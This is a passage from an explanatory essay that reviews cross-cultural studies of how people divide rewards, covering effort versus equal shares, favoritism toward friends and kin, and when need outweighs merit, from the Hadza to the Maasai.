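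The first idea extends beyond the West. Children in Osaka, Shanghai and the 13 countries acted on it, as did the Haiǁom pairs, though only by a treat or so. Even Schäfer and colleagues find it hard to imagine a culture that would reward sloth over hard work. Of the groups here, only the Samburu children did not act on it, but their task required two children to agree on a division while each had treats to gain. The cookie task, in which the child has nothing to gain, would better test whether they think work matters.

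The evidence that exact proportionality is universal is much weaker. The Haiǁom children gave the better fisher significantly less than the catch would justify, and even in Germany only about half of the pairs divided the rewards in proportion to the catch. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that exact accounting is more useful in large societies, where people often deal with someone once and have no later chance to even things out. People who will share food with each other for decades have less need to be precise. This is plausible, but the study had only one community of each kind, so other differences between a German suburb and a village in Namibia could also explain the result.

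### Refusing unequal offers

A dislike of inequality may be universal even if exact proportionality is not. Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues tested this in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (2015) with 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. The children did no work to earn the treats in this game. The experimenter offered treats to both children, and one of them, the actor, could accept the offer for both or refuse it, leaving both with nothing. Some offers gave each child one treat, while others gave the actor one and the partner four, or the actor four and the partner one.

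In all seven countries, actors came to refuse the 1–4 offer more often than the equal one. American and Canadian children did so by age four to six, and children in a Maya community in Mexico by about ten. Only children in the United States, Canada and Uganda also came to refuse the 4–1 offer, several years later.

A child gives up much more by refusing 4–1, however. Suppose a child gets one unit of satisfaction from each treat, loses α units for each treat by which the partner is ahead, and loses β units for each treat by which the partner is behind. Refusing is worth 0, because both children end up with nothing.

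- Accepting 1–4 is worth 1 − 3α, so the child refuses if α is above 1/3.
- Accepting 4–1 is worth 4 − 3β, so the child refuses if β is above 4/3.

A child who dislikes being behind and being ahead equally, with α and β both at 1, will refuse the first offer and accept the second. So children who accept 4–1 may still dislike being ahead. They might have handed over a treat or two, but they could only accept the offer or destroy all the treats. Refusing meant losing the same number of treats in every country, so that loss doesn't explain why Ugandan children refused and Peruvian children didn't. Blake and colleagues note that the Ugandan schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, but they don't know whether this was the reason.

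It is also unclear whether children refuse 1–4 because they think the offer is unfair or just because they don't want a rival to get ahead. In *Across six societies children engage in costly third-party punishment of unfair sharing*, McAuliffe, Bangayan and colleagues (2025) found that children will also give up something of their own to punish unfair sharing between others. Rivalry is a less convincing explanation there, because the child is an outsider.

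### Giving and taking among the Hadza

Blake and colleagues did not test any foragers, whom popular accounts often describe as naturally equal. Many of the Hadza of northern Tanzania still hunt and gather much of their food, and the Hadza share food widely within their camps. In *The 'I' in Egalitarianism*, Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues (2025) asked 117 Hadza adults to divide food in private between themselves and a campmate.

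The game used 12 tokens, each worth one banana chip. The participant started with either eight or four, and a campmate had the rest. Dolan (2026), in *Self-interest, not spontaneous generosity, drives equality among Hadza hunter-gatherers*, describes how the researchers used photographs to show that the campmate was real, placing the campmate's photo face down to keep them anonymous. Participants could give tokens, take them or leave the split unchanged, whereas most earlier games had allowed only giving.

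When participants started with more, 40.9 percent gave some away, 30 percent took even more, and about 29 percent changed nothing. When they started with less, about 59 percent took tokens, often more than they needed for an equal share. The most common single decision was to take everything, which happened more than 21 percent of the time, according to Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers*.

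The averages came out roughly equal only when participants started behind. But an equal average doesn't mean that people chose equality. If one participant takes all 12 tokens and three others stay at four, they average six, even though nobody chose a 6/6 split.

The starting point mattered a lot, even though the same 12 tokens were available either way and someone who simply wanted an equal split would have ignored it. Most participants disliked being behind but tolerated being ahead, much like the children who refused 1–4 and accepted 4–1. The game doesn't test whether people reward merit, because a coin toss decided who started with more.

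### How demands produce equality

Many Hadza adults keep more for themselves in private, yet food in their camps is evenly shared. One explanation is demand sharing, in which people give because others ask. A hunter who brings home a large animal has more meat than his family can eat before it rots. The surplus is worth little to him but a lot to his hungry neighbors, who ask for some. If he refuses, they keep asking and call him stingy, so he gives.

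Suppose Ana brings back 12 portions of food today and Ben brings back 12 tomorrow. Each would privately prefer to keep ten and give away two. If the one without food demands six portions each day and gets them, both eat six a day. An anthropologist who counted meals would find equal sharing, but an experimenter who asked Ana and Ben in private would find that each prefers to keep most of their own food.

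*Fiercely Egalitarian* (Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues, 2025) compared written accounts of four African hunter-gatherer groups and found other such pressures. People who often move camp can't accumulate much property, and anyone who is bullied can leave. In three of the groups, people also banded together against anyone who tried to dominate. *Egalitarianism is not Equality* (Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden, 2025) therefore proposes defining egalitarian societies by how most people manage to secure food, status and autonomy for themselves, rather than by a general love of equality. The equality is still real, and Stibbard-Hawkes told Dolan that he objects to news coverage claiming that hunter-gatherers aren't egalitarian.

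The Hadza themselves don't give demands as their main reason for sharing, though. Stibbard-Hawkes, Smith and Apicella (2022), in *Why Hunt?*, asked 110 Hadza adults to pick their top three reasons for sharing food outside the household from a list of seven. About 73 percent included the expectation that others would share with them later. Only 28 percent included requests and 30 percent complaints, both below the 43 percent that random picking would produce. People may not like to admit that they give under pressure, and a hunter who shares before anyone asks may still be avoiding a demand. But treating demand sharing as the whole explanation would be a mistake. The private game can't settle the matter, because an anonymous campmate can neither complain nor return the favor.

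Merit may also earn rewards other than food. According to older accounts, Hadza hunters got no more of the meat they brought in than anyone else in camp, although some researchers now think that their families do get a larger share. When Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues asked why people hunt or gather, 55 percent put showing others their skill among their top three reasons. A good hunter might get an ordinary portion of meat and still gain respect, which would not be measured by an experiment that looks only at how people divide food.

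People may also not treat the currency in imported games like the things they normally share. *Better to Receive Than to Give* describes earlier Hadza games that used coins worth about a day's wage. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, a study in the Congo Basin, replaced the usual tokens with candy because its BaYaka participants were used to getting food and eating it soon afterward. In Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought* (2026), Stibbard-Hawkes explains that Hadza people expect others to share hunted meat but have very different ideas about cash and grain, so their answer to how Ana and Ben should split 120 dollars might be a poor guide to how they would divide an antelope.

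## How do friendship, kinship and group membership change what people think is fair?

The Hadza adults who kept most of their tokens did not know which campmate they were sharing with, because the person's photo lay face down. Outside experiments, people usually know who they are sharing with, often a relative, a friend or a colleague. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have tested whether people use a different rule with those they are close to, and whether this depends on the country.

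### Giving up a share for a friend

In a 1984 study, the psychologists Kwok Leung and Michael Bond compared how Chinese and American participants divided a reward between themselves and a partner. The partner belonged either to the participant's ingroup (people they count as their own, such as friends) or to an outgroup (such as strangers), and had contributed either more or less than the participant. Leung and Bond expected the Chinese and American participants to differ because China scores high on collectivism, a survey-based measure of how far people put their group's goals before their own. They reasoned that collectivists keep the peace within the ingroup by being generous.

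With outgroup partners, Chinese participants generally followed equity, as North Americans did. With ingroup partners, as Morris and Leung (1999) recount in *Justice for All?*, they followed equality if they had contributed more and equity if they had contributed less. Here is what that would mean for Ana, who did two thirds of the work, and Ben:

| Who decides | Split with an outgroup partner (Ana / Ben) | Split with an ingroup partner (Ana / Ben) |
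|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 / 40 | 60 / 60 |
| Ben | 80 / 40 | 80 / 40 |

When sharing with a friend, Ana and Ben each pick the rule that pays the friend more. Ana gives up the extra 20 dollars she would get under equity, and Ben gives up the extra 20 dollars he would get under equality. The American participants did not make this sacrifice.

The Chinese pattern looks more like a rule about manners (don't press your claim against a friend) than a rule about what each person deserves. People often summarize this kind of result as "collectivists prefer equality among friends", but that is wrong, because if Ben thought equality was the fair rule between friends, he would ask for 60. Two friends who follow the Chinese pattern will disagree about the split, each insisting that the other take more, much as people argue over who gets to pay for dinner. Manners also depend on who is watching. *Reward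 allocation decisions of Chinese managers* (Hu, Hsu and Cheng, 2004) cites Leung and Bond as finding that people divided more selfishly when they were free of social pressure.

### Japan, Korea and Indonesia

If collectivism produces this generosity, other collectivist countries should show it too. Leung and Iwawaki looked for it in 1988 among Japanese, Korean and American participants and found no cultural difference in how they divided rewards. Morris and Leung list other studies that didn't find the expected pattern. In a 1985 study, Indonesians and Americans both preferred equity to equality, whether the recipient was a stranger, a friend or a relative. In a 1990 study, Koreans followed equality more closely than Japanese and Americans, who didn't differ from each other. So Koreans resembled Americans in one study but not in another two years later, which is hard to explain with a trait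 that a whole country is supposed to share.

Hui, Triandis and Yee (1991) again compared China and the United States, using a finer measure that separated two ways of departing from proportional shares: egalitarianism, which moves toward an equal split, and generosity, which favors the partner. Participants divided hypothetical money between themselves and either a friend or a colleague. A 60/60 split is both egalitarian and generous if Ana decides, but only egalitarian if Ben decides, because it gives Ben more than his proportional share.

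Chinese participants were more generous than Americans, especially to friends. They were also more egalitarian when the total reward had no limit. In that case, Ana could raise Ben's pay to her own level without losing any money.

Hui and colleagues then controlled for each participant's score on a collectivism questionnaire, which roughly means comparing Chinese and Americans with the same score. The Chinese participants' preference for equality shrank, but their extra generosity did not. Morris and Leung report that Hui and colleagues concluded that individualism and collectivism may be too broad to predict how someone will divide a particular reward.

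The questionnaire could also be at fault. Morris and Leung note that people rate themselves against the norm of their own culture, so someone in Hong Kong who is less devoted to the group than her neighbors may give herself a low score even if she is more devoted than most Americans. Konow, Saijo and Akai (2016) gave such a questionnaire to students in Los Angeles and Osaka for *Equity versus Equality*, and the Americans scored higher on both collectivism scales. Unless Californian students are more collectivist than Japanese ones, the scales don't measure what they should. If a questionnaire measures collectivism this badly, controlling for its scores can't rule out collectivism as the cause of the generosity.

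### Two theories of relationships

The word "ingroup" covers spouses, friends and teammates, who may each divide things differently. Researchers have proposed two theories about which rule people use in which kind of relationship.

The anthropologist Alan Fiske proposed that people everywhere build their social relations from four models. In communal sharing, people treat what they have as belonging to all of them and don't track who uses how much. In authority ranking, people of higher rank get more or choose first, and often owe protection in return. In equality matching, people keep things even by taking turns, returning favors in kind or splitting equally. In market pricing, they use ratios, such as pay per hour. Fiske argued that cultures differ in which model they apply to a given relationship or thing.

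The psychologists Margaret Clark and Judson Mills distinguished two kinds of relationship. In an exchange relationship, people give a benefit to repay a comparable one or because they expect one back. In a communal relationship, they give because the other person needs something, without expecting repayment. Communal relationships vary in strength, and most people will give up more for a child than for a friend.

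| Ana and Ben are | Fiske | Clark and Mills |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues | Market pricing: 80 / 40 | Exchange: 80 / 40 |
| Friends | Equality matching: 60 / 60 | Weaker communal: Ana helps with Ben's bills, up to a point |
| Siblings | Communal sharing: one pot that pays both sets of bills, about 30 / 90 | Strong communal: 30 / 90 |

The theories differ most about friends. An equal split leaves Ben 20 dollars short of his essential costs. Under equality matching, he and Ana are even, and neither owes the other anything more. In a communal relationship, Ana should care about the shortfall, though perhaps not enough to give Ben another 30 dollars and reach the full need split. Clark and Mills's theory has no separate category for equal splits, which is a weakness because friends often split things equally.

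Fiske's theory also allows for divisions outside the three usual rules. If Ana is the elder sister in a family where age matters, authority ranking could entitle her to the larger share or oblige her to look after Ben. But siblings who run a shop together might use any of the four models, so the theory has the same weakness as Deutsch's "goals" unless the researcher identifies the model before seeing the split.

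In experiments published in 1984, Clark tested part of her theory by looking at whether people kept track of who did what, instead of how they split the reward. Two people took turns at a task with a joint reward, and the second could use a pen of the same color as the first person's or a different one. Strangers tended to choose a different color, which kept each person's contribution visible, and friends did so less. This may make equity harder to apply among friends, since people who never kept track of the work can't easily divide the money in proportion to it.

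Without a record, people have to guess who did what. Leung, Kim and colleagues, in *Cultural construction of success and epistemic motives moderate American-Chinese differences*, describe how Americans tend to over-reward themselves and Chinese participants tend to over-reward the group when contributions to a group's success are unclear. They found this difference only under some conditions, but it suggests that people can be modest or self-serving while sincerely believing they are applying equity.

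### Strangers and acquaintances in Los Angeles and Osaka

Konow and colleagues measured the effects of country and relationship in the same experiment. Their 432 students, half in Los Angeles and half in Osaka, spent six minutes preparing letters for mailing, at a dollar or 150 yen per letter. They paired productive students with unproductive ones and pooled each pair's earnings. In one version, an impartial spectator divided the pool. In another, one of the two workers divided it without knowing who the other was. In a third, the two workers met face to face for up to five minutes before one of them divided the money.

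The researchers fitted a line to the decisions in each version:

share of the money = a + b × share of the letters

If people follow equity, b is 1, and a worker who prepares 10 percent more of the letters gets 10 percent more of the money. If they follow equality, b is 0. These were the estimates of b:

| Who divided the money | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial spectator | 1.06 | 0.88 |
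| Worker, partner unknown | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Worker, partner met | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The largest gap in b between the countries is 0.18, among spectators, and with only 24 spectators in each country it could easily be chance. Workers who had met their partners had a lower b than spectators, by 0.62 in the United States and 0.39 in Japan. The decider's position therefore changed b by at least twice as much as the largest difference between the countries. Among workers who had met their partners, the Japanese followed equity slightly more closely than the Americans.

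A five-minute meeting doesn't make people friends, and the meeting wasn't the only thing that changed. About half of the workers who met had also just decided together how much money to take from another pair, and the others had just learned how much another pair had left them. The workers who decided also had money at stake, so their choices reflect both fairness and self-interest.

Suppose the students had done Ana's and Ben's shares of the work. Based on the fitted lines for both countries together, Ana would keep about 82 of the 120 dollars if she decided the split and didn't know her partner, and 74 if they had met. If Ben decided, he would keep about 56 with an unknown partner and 55 with one he had met. Ben's amount should have risen toward 60 if meeting only moved people toward equality, and fallen if it only made them kinder. It hardly changed, so meeting may have done some of both.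 Workers who had met their partners also moved closer to a fully equal split when there was less money to divide. Konow and colleagues compare this to friends who split a small restaurant bill evenly instead of working out who ate what.

### A different rule or favoritism?

A relationship can change which rule people think is fair, or it can lead them to favor their own side whatever the rule. These are easier to tell apart when the person dividing the money gets none of it. Suppose a manager, Carla, divides the 120 dollars. If she would give two strangers 80/40 but gives two of her friends 60/60, friendship has changed her rule. Now suppose Ben is her cousin and Ana isn't, and Carla gives them 60/60. If she would still choose 60/60 with Ana as the cousin instead, she is applying a rule. If she would switch to 80/40, she is picking whichever rule gives her cousin more.

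In *Ingroup favoritism overrides fairness when resources are limited*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment with 58 participants in Korea. They put each participant on a red or blue team and had them allot time for math problems to two other players. A computer proposed an unequal split, such as 20 seconds and 5. The participant could accept or reject it, and a rejection split the time equally. Participants gained nothing either way, and the recipients would not know who had decided.

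| Who would benefit from the unequal split | Participants accepted |
|---|---|
| A teammate, at the expense of the other team | 64% |
| One teammate, at the expense of another | 36% |
| A member of the other team, at the expense of another | 54% |
| A member of the other team, at the expense of a teammate | 23% |

The gap between 64 and 23 percent is favoritism, since the only difference is whose side gains. The gap between 36 and 54 percent can't be this kind of favoritism, because both recipients are on the same side. Participants insisted on equality more often within their own team than within the other. They may have thought that teammates owe each other equal treatment, or they may not have cared enough about the other team to correct an unfair split. In this study, favoritism was the larger effect (41 points versus 18), even though the teams differed only by color.

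The gap in acceptance between splits that favored a teammate and splits that favored the other team grew a little when time was short, from 38 points with 25 seconds to divide to 45 points with 15. A problem took about 10 seconds, so an equal split of 15 seconds left both players with too little. Nobody had earned the time, so the study can't show whether team loyalty would also override merit.

In *Reward Allocation by Impartial Allocators to Friend or Stranger Co-Workers* (Stalans and Zinser, 1986), outsiders divided a reward between two co-workers who had performed differently and were either friends or strangers to each other. The outsiders were more likely to overlook the difference in performance, or to compensate the weaker worker, when the co-workers were strangers. This is the opposite of Deutsch's hypothesis, which predicts more equal shares for friends. The evidence is weak, as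 one of the differences fell just short of statistical significance. Still, it is a reason not to assume that outsiders will divide rewards equally between friends just because friends often do so themselves.

Personal relationships can affect how managers divide pay. Hu and colleagues asked 287 managers from 70 companies in Taiwan to divide a bonus among eight imaginary employees who had worked the same hours. The employees differed in competence, loyalty to the manager and how close they were to the manager. Competence mattered most. A competent employee with a distant relationship got 16.6 percent of the bonus on average, while an incompetent one with a close relationship got 7.6 percent. But when competence and loyalty were equal, managers gave more to employees they were close to.

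The managers made each decision twice, once knowing that the employees would see each other's shares and once knowing that they wouldn't. Close employees got 2.1 percentage points more of the bonus than distant ones in private, but only 1.4 points more in public. This advantage shrank by about 35 percent in public, while the reward for competence shrank by only about 14 percent, perhaps just because managers wanted to avoid complaints about large gaps. Managers would have had less reason to reduce the advantage for closeness in public if they had considered it entirely legitimate, so at least some of it seems to be favoritism that they expect others to object to.

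### Friends and strangers in seven societies

*Variations in limited resources allocation towards friends and strangers in children* (Butovskaya, Rostovtseva and colleagues, 2022) compared how 2,253 people aged 5 to 20 treated friends and strangers. They came from four rural groups in Tanzania (Hadza, Iraqw, Meru and Haya) and three groups in Russia (Russians, Buryats and Tuvans). Each participant made the same three choices about sharing candy with an imagined friend and with an imagined stranger. In the simplest choice, the participant got one candy regardless and decided whether the partner should get one too. About 91 percent gave the candy to a friend, and 60 percent gave it to a stranger.

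The researchers sorted the combined choices into egoistic, egalitarian, altruistic and mixed types, then estimated how well different factors predicted the type. The chi-squared statistic, a measure of how much a factor adds to the prediction, was 945 for friend versus stranger and 489 for ethnic group. The relationship predicted more, even though the model included seven ethnic groups and only two kinds of partner. These figures don't compare how many candies people gave, and they may somewhat overstate the effect of the relationship. Every participant decided for both a friend and a stranger, which probably drew attention to the difference, but no participant could make a similar comparison between ethnic groups.

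The Tanzanian groups treated strangers more equally and generously than the groups in Russia did, and distinguished less between strangers and friends. Russians and Tuvans were often egoistic with strangers but markedly altruistic with friends. No ethnic Russian was classified as egoistic when the partner was a friend, so a study that used only strangers would have made the Russians look selfish.

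These games are better evidence about generosity than about fair division. Zhu, Zhang and Liu (2022), in *Is Distributional Justice Equivalent to Prosocial Sharing in Children's Cognition?*, argue that researchers often confuse the two. When people divide something they own jointly, each has a claim and others may object to an unfair split, whereas someone sharing their own property can give as much or as little as they like. In the simplest game, nobody owned the candy beforehand, but no partner had worked for it either, so giving more to a friend doesn't show that the child thinks friends *deserve* more.

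### Across ethnic and national lines

*Ingroup* can also mean an ethnic group, and in two villages in the Republic of the Congo, this made little difference. The researchers behind *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* worked with BaYaka foragers and Bandongo fisher-farmers who live alongside each other. Participants could keep two candies or give one to an anonymous person from their own group or from the other. Here are the estimated shares of adults who gave:

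| | To their own group | To the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Bandongo | 45% | 36% |
| BaYaka | 40% | 40% |

The BaYaka rates were identical, and the uncertainty around the Bandongo rates is far larger than the gap between them. The study was a registered report, so the researchers committed to their predictions before collecting the data. They predicted that children would reach adult rates of sharing within their own group first, but the results did not support this. The game may not have been able to show this pattern, however, because the model estimated a starting rate of 42 percent for the youngest children, and the rate changed too little by adulthood for the researchers to tell when the change happened.

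Because the recipients were anonymous, the study also left out much of what governs sharing in these villages. Particular BaYaka clans have ties to particular Bandongo families, and people treat these ties as a form of kinship. A BaYaka man who hunts for a Bandongo gun owner receives the animal's head, tail and guts, plus a gift agreed beforehand. One BaYaka girl said she shares with Bandongo because "we love each other, we're family". A Bandongo boy said he shares with BaYaka "because they could help me one day". In Clark and Mills's terms, she describes the relationship between the two groups as communal, while he describes something closer to exchange. Adults in both groups said that sharing had become more transactional and that money had weakened the old ties.

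The evidence on nationality is mixed. Angelo Romano, Matthias Sutter and colleagues, in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (2021), had people decide whether to cooperate, at some cost to themselves, with a compatriot or a foreigner. People cooperated more with compatriots, to a similar degree across the countries. But *Social Preferences in a Chinese Cultural Context* (2021) reports a dictator game in China in which people gave no more to Chinese strangers than to foreign ones. They gave much less as the recipient became more socially distant, and the drop was steepest among recipients who were still fairly close to them.

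The difference may come from the games used. When a partner can also cooperate or refuse, players have to trust them, and people may expect more cooperation from compatriots without thinking that compatriots deserve more. In a dictator game, the recipient makes no decisions, so the player doesn't have to trust them.

### When people think favoritism is right

Carla might give her cousin more and feel guilty about it, or she might believe that a decent person looks after family first. In the second case, her rule of fairness includes the relationship, so she isn't breaking it.

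In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) used representative surveys of 64,000 people in 60 countries to study universalism, which they define as treating strangers the same as people one is close to. The method has people split a hypothetical sum, such as 100 dollars, between two others (Boyer-Kassem and Duchene, *How to properly measure moral universalism*). Someone who gives a relative and a stranger 50 dollars each is fully universalist, while someone who gives the relative 80 and the stranger 20 is much less so. Both give away the same total, so the method measures how people spread their generosity, not how generous they are.

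In an earlier version of the study, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2022) found large differences in universalism within and between countries. They attributed almost all of this variation to people's moral views about how to treat different relationships. Many people who favor their relatives seem to think they should, so it is risky to treat every unequal split as a lapse from fairness. The published paper also reports that more universalist countries have a wider "radius of trust", meaning that people there extend trust further beyond their own circle.

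The survey task involves no work, so it can't show how far people would disregard merit to favor a relative. A manager who splits 100 dollars 80/20 in her cousin's favor might still pay bonuses strictly by results. The split alone also doesn't show whether she is following a principle or just likes her cousin. Asking whether she would accept another manager favoring his own cousin over hers would be a better test.

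## When does need come before effort or equal shares?

A manager might give her cousin the larger share out of favoritism or because the cousin is behind on the rent, and the split alone wouldn't show which. To find out whether need counts on its own, researchers have to make it conflict with another reason for a larger share, usually by having the needier person contribute less.

### A bonus in the United States and India

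In 1984, the psychologists John Berman and Virginia Murphy-Berman and their colleagues gave Americans and Indians a scenario about how to distribute a company bonus to employees. According to *Social Fairness*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, the Americans went by each employee's contribution and the Indians went by need. For Ana and Ben, that is the difference between an 80/40 split and a 30/90 split.

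In a later study in India, Krishnan gave 76 female college students scenarios about dividing things other than money. They favored merit in some and need in others, depending largely on what they were dividing and partly on the allocator's relationship to the recipients. They considered ignoring merit the most unfair, though not significantly more so than ignoring need. The sample is small, but the results suggest that "Indians prefer need" is too broad a conclusion to draw from how people divide a bonus.

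Other studies asked people to judge someone else's decision. *Cross-cultural differences in perceptions of distributive justice* (Murphy-Berman and Berman, 2002) described an allocator who handed out a reward or a cutback according to merit or need. Including cutbacks is useful because losing pay can leave someone unable to cover the rent, while missing a bonus usually doesn't. Indonesians thought need was the fairer rule. People in Hong Kong thought merit was fairer, but they also saw the allocator who chose merit as less nice and more selfish.

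Murphy-Berman, Berman and Çukur found a similar tension among American students, whose views of how fair an allocator was differed from their views of how warm the allocator was more than Turkish students' views did. So researchers may get different answers when they ask who was fairer and who was kinder, and the gap varies by country.

In *Equity, equality and need as determinants of pay allocations* by Giacobbe-Miller, Miller and Zhang (1997), Chinese and American managers divided a hypothetical bonus. The Chinese managers gave need significantly more weight than the Americans did, but they still allocated very little of the money based on need and relied most on equality.

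### Rich students, poor students and real money

Three of the economists behind the 60-country experiment had earlier studied, with Karl Moene, how people weigh need against earnings when dividing money. *Needs vs entitlements* (Cappelen, Moene and colleagues, 2011) recruited 391 students in Norway, Germany, Uganda and Tanzania. Each student typed out a text for 30 minutes at a randomly assigned rate of 5 or 10 cents per correct word. The students then decided how to divide joint earnings with about eight partners, one at a time, knowing each partner's output, rate and nationality. One decision determined what each student took home.

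The European students earned about 55 dollars on average and the African students about 19, probably because the Europeans had more experience with computers. So the poorer student had usually earned less as well.

Europeans gave away about a third of the joint earnings whether their partner was European or African. On average, this gave African partners 46 percent more than they had earned and European partners 31 percent less. A belief in equal pay for equal time could explain this pattern without any concern for need, but among pairs who had typed similar amounts, Europeans still gave 43 percent to Africans and 37 percent to other Europeans. One student, who had earned 85 dollars, gave everything to each of four African partners and a little under half to each of three Europeans.

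The researchers then estimated how each student traded off entitlement (what people deserve for their work) against need. Leaving self-interest aside, their model says that the richer student should keep

τ × E + (1 − τ) × N

Here E is what the richer student is entitled to, N is what the richer student would keep if only need mattered, and τ is the weight on entitlement. The researchers set N at zero, so the poorer student would get everything if only need mattered.

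Suppose Ana studies in Oslo and Ben in Kampala, and the decider thinks Ana's work entitles her to 80 of the 120 dollars. At the average European τ of 0.80, Ana should keep 64 dollars. At the average African τ of 0.64, she should keep about 51. The averages hide a lot of disagreement, though:

| | European students | African students |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight on need | 20% | 36% |
| Gave need more weight than entitlement | 17% | 34% |
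| Gave need almost no weight (under 5%) | 55% | 32% |
| Predicted split with nothing at stake (European / African) | 55 / 45 | 44 / 56 |

These weights depend on how the researchers defined the need ideal. If that ideal were a 30/90 split instead of giving Ben everything, the same 64 dollars for Ana would imply a τ of 0.68, and the weight on need would rise from 20 to 32 percent. Entitlement would still outweigh need, but by less.

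Each group also tended to favor the rule that paid it more. Cappelen and colleagues say this is consistent with a self-serving bias, but they also point to egalitarian social and family structures in Uganda and Tanzania. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because every African student stood to gain from dividing by need. Need was also uncertain, because deciders had to infer it from nationality, and African university students are typically not among the poorest people in their countries.

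### Needs larger than an equal share

In *The impact of need on distributive decisions*, Kittel, Neuhofer and Schwaninger (2020) assigned each participant an exact need. They put 288 participants in Vienna and Hamburg into groups of three and gave each group 24 points to divide. Each player's need was a threshold number of points, which everyone could see. Only players who reached their threshold entered a second stage, where they could earn more points by doing sums or answering questions. The others kept just the points they had.

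One player could make a deal with either of the other two, and that deal fixed all three shares. The player left out got only what the others chose to give. This is how often players got what they needed:

| Points needed | Partner in the deal | Player left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 69% |
| 5 | 99% | 55% |
| 9 | 94% | 27% |
| 12 | 89% | 25% |

An equal share was 8 points. Raising the left-out player's need from 1 point to 5 lowered the success rate by 14 percentage points. Raising it from 5 to 9, past the equal share, lowered the rate by another 28 percentage points. Raising it from 9 to 12 made almost no difference. If people were only reacting to how many points helping required, we would expect a steadier decline. Many seem to have been willing to help someone reach an equal share but not exceed it.

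Like a player who needs 9 or 12 points, Ben needs more than an equal share, because his costs are 80 dollars and an equal share is 60. If his costs were 50 dollars, an equal split would cover them, and Ana could satisfy both rules.

Kittel and colleagues suspect that some players used equality as a respectable excuse for keeping more. Some players were certainly selfish, since almost a third of the left-out players who needed only one point didn't get it. Partners in the deal did much better at every threshold, but they could refuse a bad offer, so their success reflects bargaining power more than concern for need.

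### Asking a Maasai partner for cattle

The participants in both experiments were strangers. The Maasai, who herd livestock in Kenya and Tanzania, help those in need through lasting partnerships called *osotua*, literally "umbilical cord". Cronk (2007), in *The influence of cultural framing on play in the trust game*, interviewed ten men in Kenya about *osotua*, and they agreed on almost everything. A partner asks only when he is in need and only for what he needs. The other gives it if he can, and nobody records a debt. Gifts may go in one direction indefinitely, and children inherit the relationship.

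The Maasai also make loans, called *esile*. A lender who forgives an unpaid loan may from then on call the borrower *Pasile*, "one whose debt I have forgiven", which Aktipis, de Aguiar and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperation in an Uncertain World*, describe as a mild public reproach. Osotua differs from both loans and ordinary charity:

| | Charity | Loan (esile) | Osotua |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the giver help? | No | No | Yes, if he can do so safely |
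| What does the receiver owe? | Nothing | Repayment | Help if the giver is ever in need |
| What counts as cheating? | Faking need | Not repaying | Faking need, or refusing when able |

Suppose Ana and Ben have split the 120 dollars 80/40, and they are osotua partners. Ben is 40 dollars short of his essential costs, so he asks Ana for 40. She has 60 left after her own costs and gives him the 40. Osotua covers Ben's shortfall but doesn't even out what remains, so Ana ends up with 40 dollars and Ben with 80. Under the need rule, they would have 30 and 90. Osotua also differs from demand sharing among the Hadza, where people may ask for some of whatever a hunter brings home.

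This restraint may explain a surprising result from a trust game that Cronk ran with 50 pairs of Maasai men. Each player started with 100 shillings. The first player could give some to the second, Cronk tripled the gift, and the second player could send some back. Half the pairs also heard the sentence "This is an osotua game."

On average, players gave 28 percent of what they had in the osotua games and 35 percent in the others, even though osotua is a word for generous partnership. First players also expected less back in the osotua games. Nobody in the game was in need, so osotua gave them no reason to make large gifts, and an osotua gift isn't an investment. The evidence is only suggestive, because the drop among first players alone was not statistically significant.

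### Why herders might not keep accounts

Aktipis and colleagues used a simulation to compare osotua with loans. Two herders each began with 70 animals and needed at least 64 to support a family. Herds usually grew slowly, but drought or disease occasionally killed a large part of a herd. Under both rules, a herder asked for help when his herd fell below 64. A lender refused if the borrower still owed him animals, whereas an osotua partner gave whatever he could spare.

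Suppose Ana has 100 animals and Ben has 80. Drought cuts Ben's herd to 56, and Ana gives him the 8 he needs. A second drought then cuts his herd from 64 to about 45. Ana has 92 and can easily spare the 19 he now needs. She gives them under osotua, but under the loan rule she refuses because Ben hasn't repaid the first 8, and he is most likely to be in debt when he most needs help.

Simulated herds lasted longest under osotua, less long with loans, and the shortest time with no help. But osotua beat loans only when partners honored at least 80 percent of the requests they had enough livestock to meet. Aktipis and colleagues also think loans make sense when people can predict who will be short and when. The simulation shows why a need rule might survive among herders, but not whether the herders think it is fair.

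Maasai may also be less strict about need than the rules suggest. For *In need-based sharing, sharing is more important than need*, Lightner, Pisor and Hagen (2023) asked 218 Maasai in Tanzania to imagine owning 20 cows and getting a request from an osotua partner. Some heard that the partner had suffered a drought, and others heard that he wanted cattle to pay bridewealth for a second wife. They offered an average of 2.8 cows for the drought and 2.4 for the bridewealth, and only one person offered nothing.

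Lightner and colleagues explain this with a simulation of their own. Unnecessary requests barely harmed herd survival as long as people in real need could still get help, but refusals harmed it a lot. Giving is therefore safer when need is uncertain. However, the cows were hypothetical, and it is easier to be generous with hypothetical cows than with real ones.

### Who decides what Ben needs?

Need is harder to measure than the letters, typed words or fish an experimenter can count, partly because people can hide what they have. Maasai wealth is unusually visible because it is livestock kept outdoors. Aktipis and colleagues checked whether herders disguised their wealth by keeping animals in other people's herds. Among 183 herders in Kenya, the correlation between the animals a man kept and the animals he owned was 0.98, so a neighbor could judge his wealth quite well by looking at his herd.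 Ana can't check Ben's bank balance this way. Claessens and three colleagues reported in 2021 that need-based systems are more vulnerable to cheating when resources are hidden.

Even if Ana knows all of Ben's bills, she has to decide which of them are needs. Medicine clearly is one, but rent on a large apartment in an expensive neighborhood is harder to judge. Kittel and colleagues note that philosophers often define needs as what a person requires for a full life, which includes taking part in society as well as staying alive. Nobody has produced a complete list, and the man who wants a second wife may sincerely believe that he needs cattle.

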